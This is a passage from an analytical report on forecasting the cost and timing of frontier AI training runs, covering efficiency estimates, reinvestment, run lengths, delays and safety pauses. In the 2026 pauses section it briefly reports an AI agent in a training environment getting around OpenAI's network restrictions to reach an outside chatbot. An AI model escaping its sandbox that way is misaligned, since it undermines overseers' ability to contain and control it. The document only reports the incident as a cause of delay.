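When training becomes more efficient, people often confuse the forecast cost of reaching a fixed capability with the forecast cost of a developer's next flagship run. Suppose a developer plans a $500 million run and then finds methods six times as efficient. It could train the planned model for about $83 million, or spend the full $500 million and get a much better one. The cost of reaching the planned model's capability falls sixfold either way, but the cost of the next flagship run depends on what the developer does with the $417 million it could save.

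### How researchers measure efficiency

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability that extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, using three families of its Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

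e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9

That is the source of the sixfold figure, which is very uncertain because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range is a factor of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

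| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Cost of matching a $500 million run a year later |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3× | $167 million |
| Tadepalli, four estimates pooled | 2.5× (1.5 to 7.5) | $200 million |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× (1 to 50) | $83 million |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9× (3 to 40) | $56 million |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites evidence of a tenfold gain every two to five years, or between 1.6-fold and 3.2-fold a year, which puts its threefold figure at the fast end of the range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools three estimates for training with one for running finished models, and notes that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

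Figures for the price of *using* models, such as Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall, don't belong in this table. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the newest frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and did more computing per question. Training costs have followed the same pattern, falling for a given level of capability but rising for the best models.

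### Gains that grow with scale

The formula used by Ho and colleagues assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of computing in small and large runs. They had too little data to test this assumption, and it is wrong for some important methods. According to figures that Tadepalli cites, algorithms became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Methods whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700 to that gain, and all other methods together contributed a factor of 2.6.

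Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, the design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is 1.8 at 10²² FLOP and 5.2 at 10²⁶.

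A developer that tested this design at 10²² FLOP and applied the result to a $500 million run of 10²⁶ FLOP would expect to match its planned model for about $270 million, but the true cost would be $97 million. Some methods make small runs worse, so a developer that tests only at small scale might reject them. Extrapolating the saving to larger runs is also risky, because it may not keep growing at the same rate. Developers therefore have to test new methods in fairly large runs, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites as one reason most of their research computing goes to experiments.

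Scale also affects how a developer should measure its own progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tests the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain is 2.5-fold. The larger number is right for estimating what the new model would have cost with the old methods, while the smaller one is better for someone who wants to repeat the 2025 model cheaply.

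### The reinvested share

Let g be the gain in efficiency and r the *reinvested share*, the part of the potential saving that the developer puts back into the run:

cost = planned cost × [1 ÷ g + r × (1 − 1 ÷ g)]

With g at 6, the $500 million run costs $83 million if r is 0, $292 million if r is 0.5 and $500 million if r is 1. The share r can also exceed 1, because a more productive run may justify spending more than $500 million.

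How much new money depends on what extra capability earns. Suppose each doubling of effective computing (FLOP multiplied by efficiency) adds the same number of dollars to revenue. An extra 1 percent of computing then earns the same amount before and after the gain, so the most profitable budget stays at $500 million and r is 1. Now suppose each doubling raises revenue by the same percentage, so that revenue is proportional to effective computing raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. The most profitable budget then grows by a factor of:

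g^(a ÷ (1 − a))

If *a* is 0.1, doubling effective computing raises revenue by 7 percent, the budget rises to $610 million, and r is about 1.3. If *a* is 0.3, doubling it raises revenue by 23 percent, the budget rises to $1.1 billion, and r is 2.4. Both values of *a* are illustrative. A developer could estimate its own value from how its sales responded to past models, but an outsider would struggle to.

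Past cost growth gives a rough upper bound on the industry's reinvested share. At the 3.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's recent trend, a $500 million run would be followed a year later by one costing $1.75 billion. With sixfold algorithmic progress, that implies a reinvested share of 4. Much of the increase came from investors and growing sales and would have happened without better algorithms, so the true share is probably well below 4. A share near zero is also implausible, because it would mean that developers would have raised their spending 21-fold without better algorithms.

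A developer may also reinvest its savings without spending them on the final run. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so Anthropic has a reason to spend any savings on experiments. Anthropic's low training compute in 2026 and OpenAI's smaller final run for GPT-5 are both consistent with a developer reinvesting all its savings but giving the final run less than its full share.

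Comparing runs that followed unusually large efficiency gains with runs that followed ordinary ones would give better evidence. If the runs after large gains tended to cost less than the trend predicted, the reinvested share, r, would be below 1. The comparison requires each run's efficiency gain and cost, and developers rarely publish either. Regular figures from Anthropic on how it allocates its computing would help. Until such data are available, r is a judgement, and values from 0.5 to 1.5 would put the cost of the $500 million run between $292 million and $708 million.

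A cap on capability would make the $83 million limit more realistic. If the limits proposed in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) covered pretraining loss alone, only pretraining would be certain to get cheaper. If $400 million of the $500 million run went to pretraining and $100 million to reinforcement learning, a sixfold gain in pretraining efficiency would cut the total to $167 million. Kaplan warns, in Radar Digital's account, that developers might do more reinforcement learning in response, which would push the cost back up. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the cap prevented them from using. A forecaster should therefore expect low costs only while the cap lasts. Once it ended, a developer could use several years of accumulated improvements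 in one run, and the cost of that run would again depend on how much the developer chose to spend.

Without a cap, a forecaster using the reference trend should not adjust for ordinary algorithmic progress. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023 while algorithms were improving, so the trend already includes the way developers usually respond, and dividing it by the usual sixfold yearly gain would be a serious mistake. In the formula, g should be the actual gain divided by the usual one. If algorithms improved 12-fold in a year, g would be 2, and a trend value of $500 million would fall to no lower than $250 million.

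### Whether progress has sped up

The adjustment therefore matters only if algorithms are now improving faster than when the trend was fitted. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. McCandlish said much the same about the latest gains, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026).

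Outside estimates give algorithms a smaller role. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.30 with no extra computing. That is a little over half of the total, though the plausible range runs from a fifth to nine tenths. The remaining 0.25 units imply that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI estimates from other data, so the split is at least consistent with that estimate. Kaplan can see Anthropic's internal results, and the company may well rely on algorithms more than its competitors do. But even if Kaplan is right that algorithms account for a larger share of past progress, that doesn't show that algorithmic progress is speeding up.

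METR, an independent evaluator, looked for a speed-up directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and that growth in its training compute can't account for the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the present speed-up to AI assistance.

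METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure was 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest evidence.

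On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic went through the same one-time shift a year later, and AI assistance may have had little to do with it. The lower figure for all companies together fits this explanation. METR itself thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, and its case for AI assistance rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

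Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As the October report suggests, that increase alone doesn't show that a training run needs less computing.

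OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss falls both when a developer improves its algorithms and when it uses more compute, so the faster decline is consistent with training runs becoming cheaper or much more expensive.

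If Anthropic's speed-up was a one-time shift, the cost forecast needs a single adjustment, but a lasting speed-up would create a large new gap every year because efficiency gains multiply. If efficiency usually grows sixfold a year, doubling the pace would make it grow 36-fold, six times the usual gain. A trend value of $500 million could then fall to $83 million within a year if developers reinvested nothing, or rise well above $500 million if higher returns attracted new money. METR measured capability rather than efficiency, so its estimate can't replace g in the formula, but it is a reason to widen the interval in both directions.

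### What an old run is evidence of

The move towards reinforcement learning makes a developer's record less useful for forecasting. The record consists almost entirely of pretraining costs, so it provides little information about the cost of the reinforcement learning stage of the next flagship run.

OpenAI's models show that a better pretraining result doesn't always mean a more capable model. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, one of the company's reasoning models, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149. The two scores came from different test configurations, so the exact gap is unreliable. Still, a forecaster who assumed that OpenAI could improve on GPT-4.5 only with a larger pretraining run would have been wrong.

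When the training algorithm changes, a forecaster can estimate the costs of pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. Suppose the $500 million trend cost for the hypothetical developer's fourth run consists of $300 million for pretraining and $200 million for reinforcement learning. The developer's three earlier runs, which were almost entirely pretraining, raised its forecast to 1.6 times the trend. If that multiple applies only to pretraining, the forecast is $480 million plus $200 million, or $680 million, compared with $800 million if it applies to both stages. A developer that spends heavily on one stage may also spend heavily on the other, so the best forecast is probably between those two totals.

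### Discounting old runs

When costs can't be split by stage, the forecaster has to decide how much the old runs still count. Let ρ be the correlation, across developers, between their average deviation before the change and their average after it. If ρ is 1, developers that spent more than the trend before the change still do, to the same extent. If ρ is 0, their old habits reveal nothing about the new ones. When the change comes, the forecaster adjusts the forecast deviation and the variance of θ, the developer's long-run average:

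new forecast deviation = ρ × old forecast deviation

new variance = ρ² × old variance + (1 − ρ²) × τ²

Any later runs then update the forecast in the usual way. The table shows this for the developer whose three runs cost 1, 4 and 2 times the trend.

| ρ | Forecast if all three runs came before the change | Forecast if only the first two did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 million | $800 million |
| 0.5 | $630 million | $730 million |
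| 0 | $500 million | $660 million |

If all three runs predate the change and ρ is 0.5, the 90% interval extends by a factor of 4.2 in either direction, compared with 3.5 when the old runs count fully. One run under the new methods restores much of the precision that the discount removed.

There are too few developers to measure ρ. Even if five of them had long records on both sides of the change and showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.96. The forecaster therefore has to estimate ρ from what changed. It should be near 1 for a developer that added a modest reinforcement learning stage to its usual pretraining, and much lower for one that stopped scaling up pretraining and moved most of its computing to the new stage.

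### Starting a new reference class

Other developers' old runs raise the same problem for the reference trend, and whether to discard them depends mostly on the number of new runs. Suppose single runs scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.39 in log10 cost, the value for the narrow class in the running example. The average of five new runs then has a standard error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. If the change in algorithms moved typical costs by less than that, the old trend will usually be closer to the truth than the average of the five runs. Adding a reinforcement learning stage that costs as much as pretraining doubles the total, which justifies discarding the old runs, but a stage that costs a quarter as much raises the total only 1.25-fold, which is too little.

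The size of the shift is seldom known in advance, so credibility weighting is safer than a strict choice. If such changes typically move costs by a factor of two either way, a standard deviation of 0.3, the weight on the average of the five new runs is:

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.39² ÷ 5) = 0.75

The old trend keeps the remaining quarter and still supplies the growth rate, which five runs can't establish.

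Sorting runs by whether they included large-scale reinforcement learning is better than sorting them by date, although outsiders will sometimes have to guess which runs did. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their training algorithms more than a year apart, so a single date would put some runs in the wrong class. The evidence for a single date is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

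Runs in the new class can still differ widely in cost, because copying a method is cheaper than inventing it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively puts o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that preceded it, at 4 × 10²⁵. Later developers can also train on a leading model's outputs, which Epoch AI thinks may reduce the compute needed several-fold. A developer at the frontier has no stronger public model to learn from, so a forecast based mainly on later developers' runs would underestimate the cost of its next run.

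## Forecasting when a run will start and finish

A cost forecast needs a date because the reference trend keeps rising. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a trend value of $500 million becomes about $775 million in six months. A developer that postpones a run it has already designed may not pay more for it, but developers often use the extra time to plan a bigger run.

### The stages of a schedule

Before it can release a flagship model, a developer has to obtain chips and data, train the model and test it.

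| Stage | Causes of delay | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for chips and data | Late data centers, too little good text | Data center capacity, some contracts |
| Training | Hardware faults, disappointing results, pauses | Sometimes the length, usually after release |
| Testing | Weak results, safety work, outside review | The release date |

Outsiders know most about the chips. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list 11 large AI data centers using figures that Epoch AI compiled from public sources. In early 2026 their capacity ranged from the equivalent of 63,000 H100s at a Google site in Oklahoma to 476,000 at a Meta site in Ohio. The hypothetical developer's fourth run, at 400 million H100-hours, would take 35 days using the whole Ohio site or almost nine months using the whole Oklahoma site. But outsiders seldom know how much of a site a company will use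 for one run.

Suppose a developer expects to wait four months for chips, train for three and test for two, with standard deviations of two months, one month and one month. The expected total is nine months. If the stages vary independently, their variances add up to 6, so the total has a standard deviation of about 2.4 months and a 90% interval of five to 13 months. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the wait for chips, so news about a data center can improve the forecast more than news about the run. The stages may not be independent, because a disappointing model can lengthen both training and testing, which makes a very late release more likely.

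### Why schedule and cost errors go together

The length of a run depends on the same chip-hours as its cost:

duration = productive chip-hours ÷ (number of chips × share of time spent training)

A training run that needs 400 million chip-hours takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days, on 200,000 H100s that never stop. If the chips train only 90 percent of the time, the run takes 93 days. The developer then pays for 444 million chip-hours, which at $2 each raises the cost from $800 million to $889 million.

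With the cluster fixed, any error in the chip-hours changes the duration and the cost by the same factor. In the earlier forecast, the fourth run had a 38 percent chance of costing more than $1 billion. At $2 an hour and with no interruptions, a run that expensive would last more than 104 days. A forecaster who treated cost and duration as independent would put the chance of exceeding both figures at 14 percent instead of 38 percent. This underestimate matters to a developer whose funding has to last until the release.

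An error in the forecast number of chips changes how long the run takes but not its rental-equivalent cost. If only 100,000 chips arrive, half the planned number, the run takes twice as long but needs the same chip-hours. A late data center can therefore delay a run without making it more expensive, unless the developer is already paying for idle chips.

### How long runs last

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. Training time across these models grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

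That growth probably can't continue for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better hardware and algorithms. They consider a developer with a fixed budget that wants as much computing as possible by a deadline. If the computing a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline yields an amount proportional to:

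L × e^(−g × L)

A longer run has more time to compute, but it has to start earlier, on worse hardware. The two effects balance when the run's length, L, is 1 ÷ g. Better algorithms increase g because they make each operation more useful, and rising budgets increase it because a developer that waits can buy more chips.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
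| Hardware, 2022 estimate | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms, 2022 estimates | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets, 2022 estimates | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI's later estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| The same, with sixfold algorithmic progress | 2.09 | 5.7 months |

Epoch AI later estimated that hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. It left out budget growth because a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run, and so has less reason to wait for more money. The 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

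The last row uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate from the previous section. If algorithms improve that fast, some runs may already be close to the limit. Epoch AI's range of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5 has a midpoint of about four months on a logarithmic scale.

Real developers rarely work to a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, and that in any quarter the largest new model will come from a laboratory that chose a run length close to the best one. Their argument is weaker for developers that rent a small part of a cloud company's capacity, because those developers can wait and then train briefly on many more chips.

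The limit is also soft. By the formula above, a run half as long as the best length still gets 82 percent as much effective computing by the deadline, and one twice as long gets 74 percent. A forecaster should treat a ten-month run as unlikely but not impossible. If runs stop getting longer, developers will need larger clusters to keep training compute growing at the same pace, and the wait for chips will become a bigger part of the schedule.

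Clancy and Naugle report much faster growth in run length. In their sample of notable models, the median rose from 347 hours in 2023 to 612 in 2024 and 1,572 in 2025 (from about 14 days to 66). But the average fell slightly in 2024, and the number of models with a published training time dropped from 41 in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Much of the increase may therefore come from a change in which developers publish training times. Few of these models are flagships, so Epoch AI's trend is the better guide for a flagship run.

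Clancy and Naugle also calculated training times from FLOP and chip counts, scaled the results, and compared them with reported times, which is a useful check on outside estimates. The calculated times ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported ones, with a median of 0.96. Part of the agreement may be circular, because Epoch AI sometimes works out a model's FLOP from its reported chip-hours.

### Hardware interruptions

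Thousands of chips train a model in step, so one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining the largest Llama 3 model. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

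Even so, the chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Sevilla and colleagues note that, according to Meta's logbook for OPT-175B from two years earlier, staff had to find and repair failures by hand, and these failures prevented continuous runs of more than a day or two. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, later kept 9,600 chips training for 97 percent of a three-month period despite more than 44,000 detected failures.

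If 90 percent of a run's time is productive, interruptions make the run 11 percent longer. That is 0.05 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.33 for the cost of the fourth run. Apertus took 90 days to complete 61 days of computing, which suggests that less experienced teams can lose far more time. But hardware faults are unlikely to explain a delay of several months for a leading developer.

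### Credibility for event rates

Outsiders often don't know whether a run has started, but they can still estimate how often a developer completes one by using a version of credibility theory for counts of events.

This version assumes that a developer's flagship runs follow a *Poisson process*, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate. A *gamma distribution*, a standard choice for quantities that can't be negative, describes how that rate varies between developers. Suppose developers average one flagship run every 12 months, and the standard deviation of their rates is half the average rate. Dividing the average rate by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives 4, so the prior counts for as much as four runs observed over 48 months.

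If a developer has completed three flagship runs in 24 months, the forecaster adds the runs and the months:

forecast rate = (4 + 3) ÷ (48 + 24) = 7 ÷ 72 runs per month

That is one run every 10.3 months. The basic credibility formula gives the same answer with months in place of runs:

Z = 24 ÷ (24 + 48) = 1/3

The developer's own rate of one run every eight months gets a third of the weight, and the prior's rate of one every 12 months gets two-thirds.

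If nine more months pass without a run, the count stays at seven and the record lengthens to 81 months, so the forecast rate falls to 7 ÷ 81 runs per month, or one run every 11.6 months. A forecast based only on the gaps between completed runs would stay the same however long the developer went without a run.

The evidence is weak, however. For any period of s months after the original 72, the model gives:

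chance of no run = (72 ÷ (72 + s))⁷

The chance of going nine months without a run is 44 percent, so a gap of that length is not unusual. Such a gap lowers the chance of a run in the following 12 months only from 66 percent to 62 percent.

Starting the record on the day a developer finished its first run makes its runs look more frequent than they are. The hypothetical developer with three runs a year apart would have three runs in 24 months, or one every eight months, although the two yearly gaps are evidence of one run a year. The forecaster should start the record at a date chosen for some other reason, such as when the company first had enough money for a flagship run, or leave the first run out of the count.

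### Planned generations

Developers plan their models in generations. They need time to gather chips, test new methods and build on the previous model, so an immediate successor to a flagship is very unlikely, and the chance of a new run rises with time since the last one. A Poisson process doesn't capture this because it treats a run as equally likely a month after a flagship and a year after. With the rate at 7 ÷ 72 per month, it gives a 9 percent chance that the developer will complete another flagship within a month of the last one.

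If a developer's time between finished generations is normally distributed with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of three months, nine months without a finished run suggest that the next one is close. The chance that it finishes within the following six months is 81 percent, compared with 39 percent under the Poisson model. The planned model is better when a developer has a regular rhythm. The Poisson model suits an outsider who knows only how many runs a developer has completed, and its wide range is appropriate in that case.

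The planned model is unreliable after a very long silence. After 18 months, it would give a 94 percent chance of a run within the next three months, even though it is more likely that something has gone wrong or the developer has changed its plans.

### Orion and Behemoth

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came 23 months after GPT-4. In *The $19.6 billion pivot*, Kahn (2025) reports that two former employees said the model, code-named Orion, was originally supposed to be GPT-5. In April 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Stanford students that the company could say with a high degree of scientific certainty that GPT-5 would be much smarter than GPT-4. TechSpot, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected the model in mid-2024.

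OpenAI did at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting several months. The first was slower than planned, which suggested that a full-scale run would take a very long time and cost more. The results also disappointed the researchers, and other reports described little improvement in coding and mathematics. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about eight months after Microsoft had expected GPT-5. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 14 months after Microsoft's expected date.

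Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Meta originally planned to launch it at a developer conference in April 2025. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the launch moved to June and then to "fall or later", and that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* quotes a New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. The teams working on Behemoth stopped testing it after Meta set up a new research unit in the summer of 2025. Fortune (2026) describes Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as that unit's first model and Llama 4 as Meta's last model before it.

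| Run | Expected release | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Mid-2024, as GPT-5 | Released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 | About 8 months |
| Behemoth | April 2025, then June, then fall or later | Trained but not released | No release |

The expected dates come from unnamed sources and a partner's hopes, so the delays are approximate. In both cases the main problem was model quality, which a forecast based only on chips and hours would have missed. Smaller projects can fail for the same reason. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI had scrapped Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, by mid-2023 because it fell short of expectations.

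Abandoned runs leave a gap in the cost record and also distort the estimated rate of runs. An outsider who counts releases would record Behemoth only as months without a release, although Meta completed the run and paid for it. If a developer abandons one run in four and releases a model every 10.3 months, it finishes or gives up a run about every 7.7 months. A chip supplier needs the 7.7-month interval, while the 10.3-month interval is more useful to a customer waiting for the next model.

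### Pauses and reviews in 2026

In 2026, developers began stopping runs for safety reasons, a cause of delay that forecasters can't predict from earlier records. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company paused the work after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. When the paper was published on August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

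In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. Outsiders who watch only release dates might therefore see no sign of a pause for months. 刘 also reports that some online commenters suspect laboratories could use safety as an excuse when runs are going badly. It is hard to tell from outside whether a laboratory has paused a run for safety or because the run is going badly.

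The next pause came within weeks. On September 20, an AI agent in a training environment got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one, and did not rule out further pauses.

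Restarting a run from the beginning can delay it far more than a pause. The hypothetical developer's 200,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day at $2 per chip per hour. An 11-day pause would cost $106 million if the chips stood idle, and less if they could serve customers. Discarding the 93-day run halfway through would waste 46 days and about $440 million of computing. That money counts as development cost, so a forecast of the final run alone would omit it.

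New safeguards slow runs down even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's inference, the computing it uses to produce output, adds roughly 20 percent to that computing. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. If the $200 million reinforcement learning stage from the previous section consisted entirely of monitored inference, monitoring would add $40 million and, on the same cluster, make the stage take 20 percent longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which could add a review in the middle of a run.

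Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay sets out principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. According to the post, the company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The essay proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days.

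The proposed wait applies to using a model inside the company, so it would mainly delay the next generation. If a developer can't prepare its next run without the new model's help, a 12-month cycle would stretch to 14 or 15 months. A developer that could keep working with its older models would be delayed less. Government access before release would lengthen the testing stage. A month-long review would delay the release by up to a month, or less if the developer ran its own tests at the same time, and wouldn't add to the run's chip-hours.

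There are too few pauses to estimate their frequency, so a forecaster has to allow for them by judgement. One might assume a 50 percent chance of a two-week pause and a 10 percent chance of restarting the 93-day run from halfway. Together these add about 12 days to the average finishing date. The more serious risk, which the average doesn't show, is the one in ten chance of finishing at least a month and a half late.

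Known pauses also affect the estimate of a developer's usual rate. If the developer in the earlier example had paused work for six weeks of the nine silent months, those weeks would be little evidence of how often it normally completes a run. Leaving them out changes the forecast rate from 7 ÷ 81 to 7 ÷ 79.5 runs per month, or one run every 11.4 months of normal work. The forecaster then adds any expected future pauses to get a calendar date.

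## How well cost forecasts have done

Several people have published forecasts of the most expensive AI training run of a given year, and most of those years have now passed. The forecasts are still hard to score because no developer has disclosed the cost of a record-setting run, so every outcome below is an outside estimate. The two most important estimates use figures from Epoch AI, which puts the run for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) at $490 million. Its ranges for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025) imply a rental cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a midpoint of about $390 million.

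### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast spending on training runs to estimate when developers could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra forecast that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that spending would then double about every 2.5 years.

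Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, which is twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. But Cotra expected the most expensive run to produce a model that its developer never released, and to cost two to eight times as much as the runs for released models. A single secret run at twice Grok 4's cost would make the forecast exactly right, and outsiders might never hear of it. By 2022 Cotra thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely, which fits the published estimates better.

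The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back from 2026 at Cotra's whole model. It finds that Cotra was close on spending growth and the price of computing, but far too low on algorithmic progress, forecasting improvement of 30 percent a year when the later estimate was 200 percent. That error made Cotra's date for transformative AI badly wrong. It affected the spending forecast much less, because that forecast doesn't depend directly on algorithmic efficiency.

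Two years after Cotra's report, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about global risks. One question was about the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports median forecasts of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts.

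OpenAI probably did most of GPT-4.5's training in 2024. If so, the superforecasters' median of $35 million was too low by a factor of almost four at the bottom of GPT-4.5's estimated cost range and eleven at its midpoint. The forecast looks much better under a stricter reading of the date, which excludes GPT-4.5 because it was released in 2025. The median was close to GPT-4's estimated amortized cost of $40 million, though the estimate at rental prices is about $80 million.

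Their longer forecast can't be defended in the same way. They expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4's training cost passed that figure in 2025.

The forecasters' written reasons help explain the error. Some thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, or cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset any growth. One team noted that an earlier, faster trend would have put the largest run of 2021 at $200 million to $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. That trend had not held, but costs still grew 2.4-fold a year, far faster than the 6 to 11 percent a year that the superforecasters' range implied.

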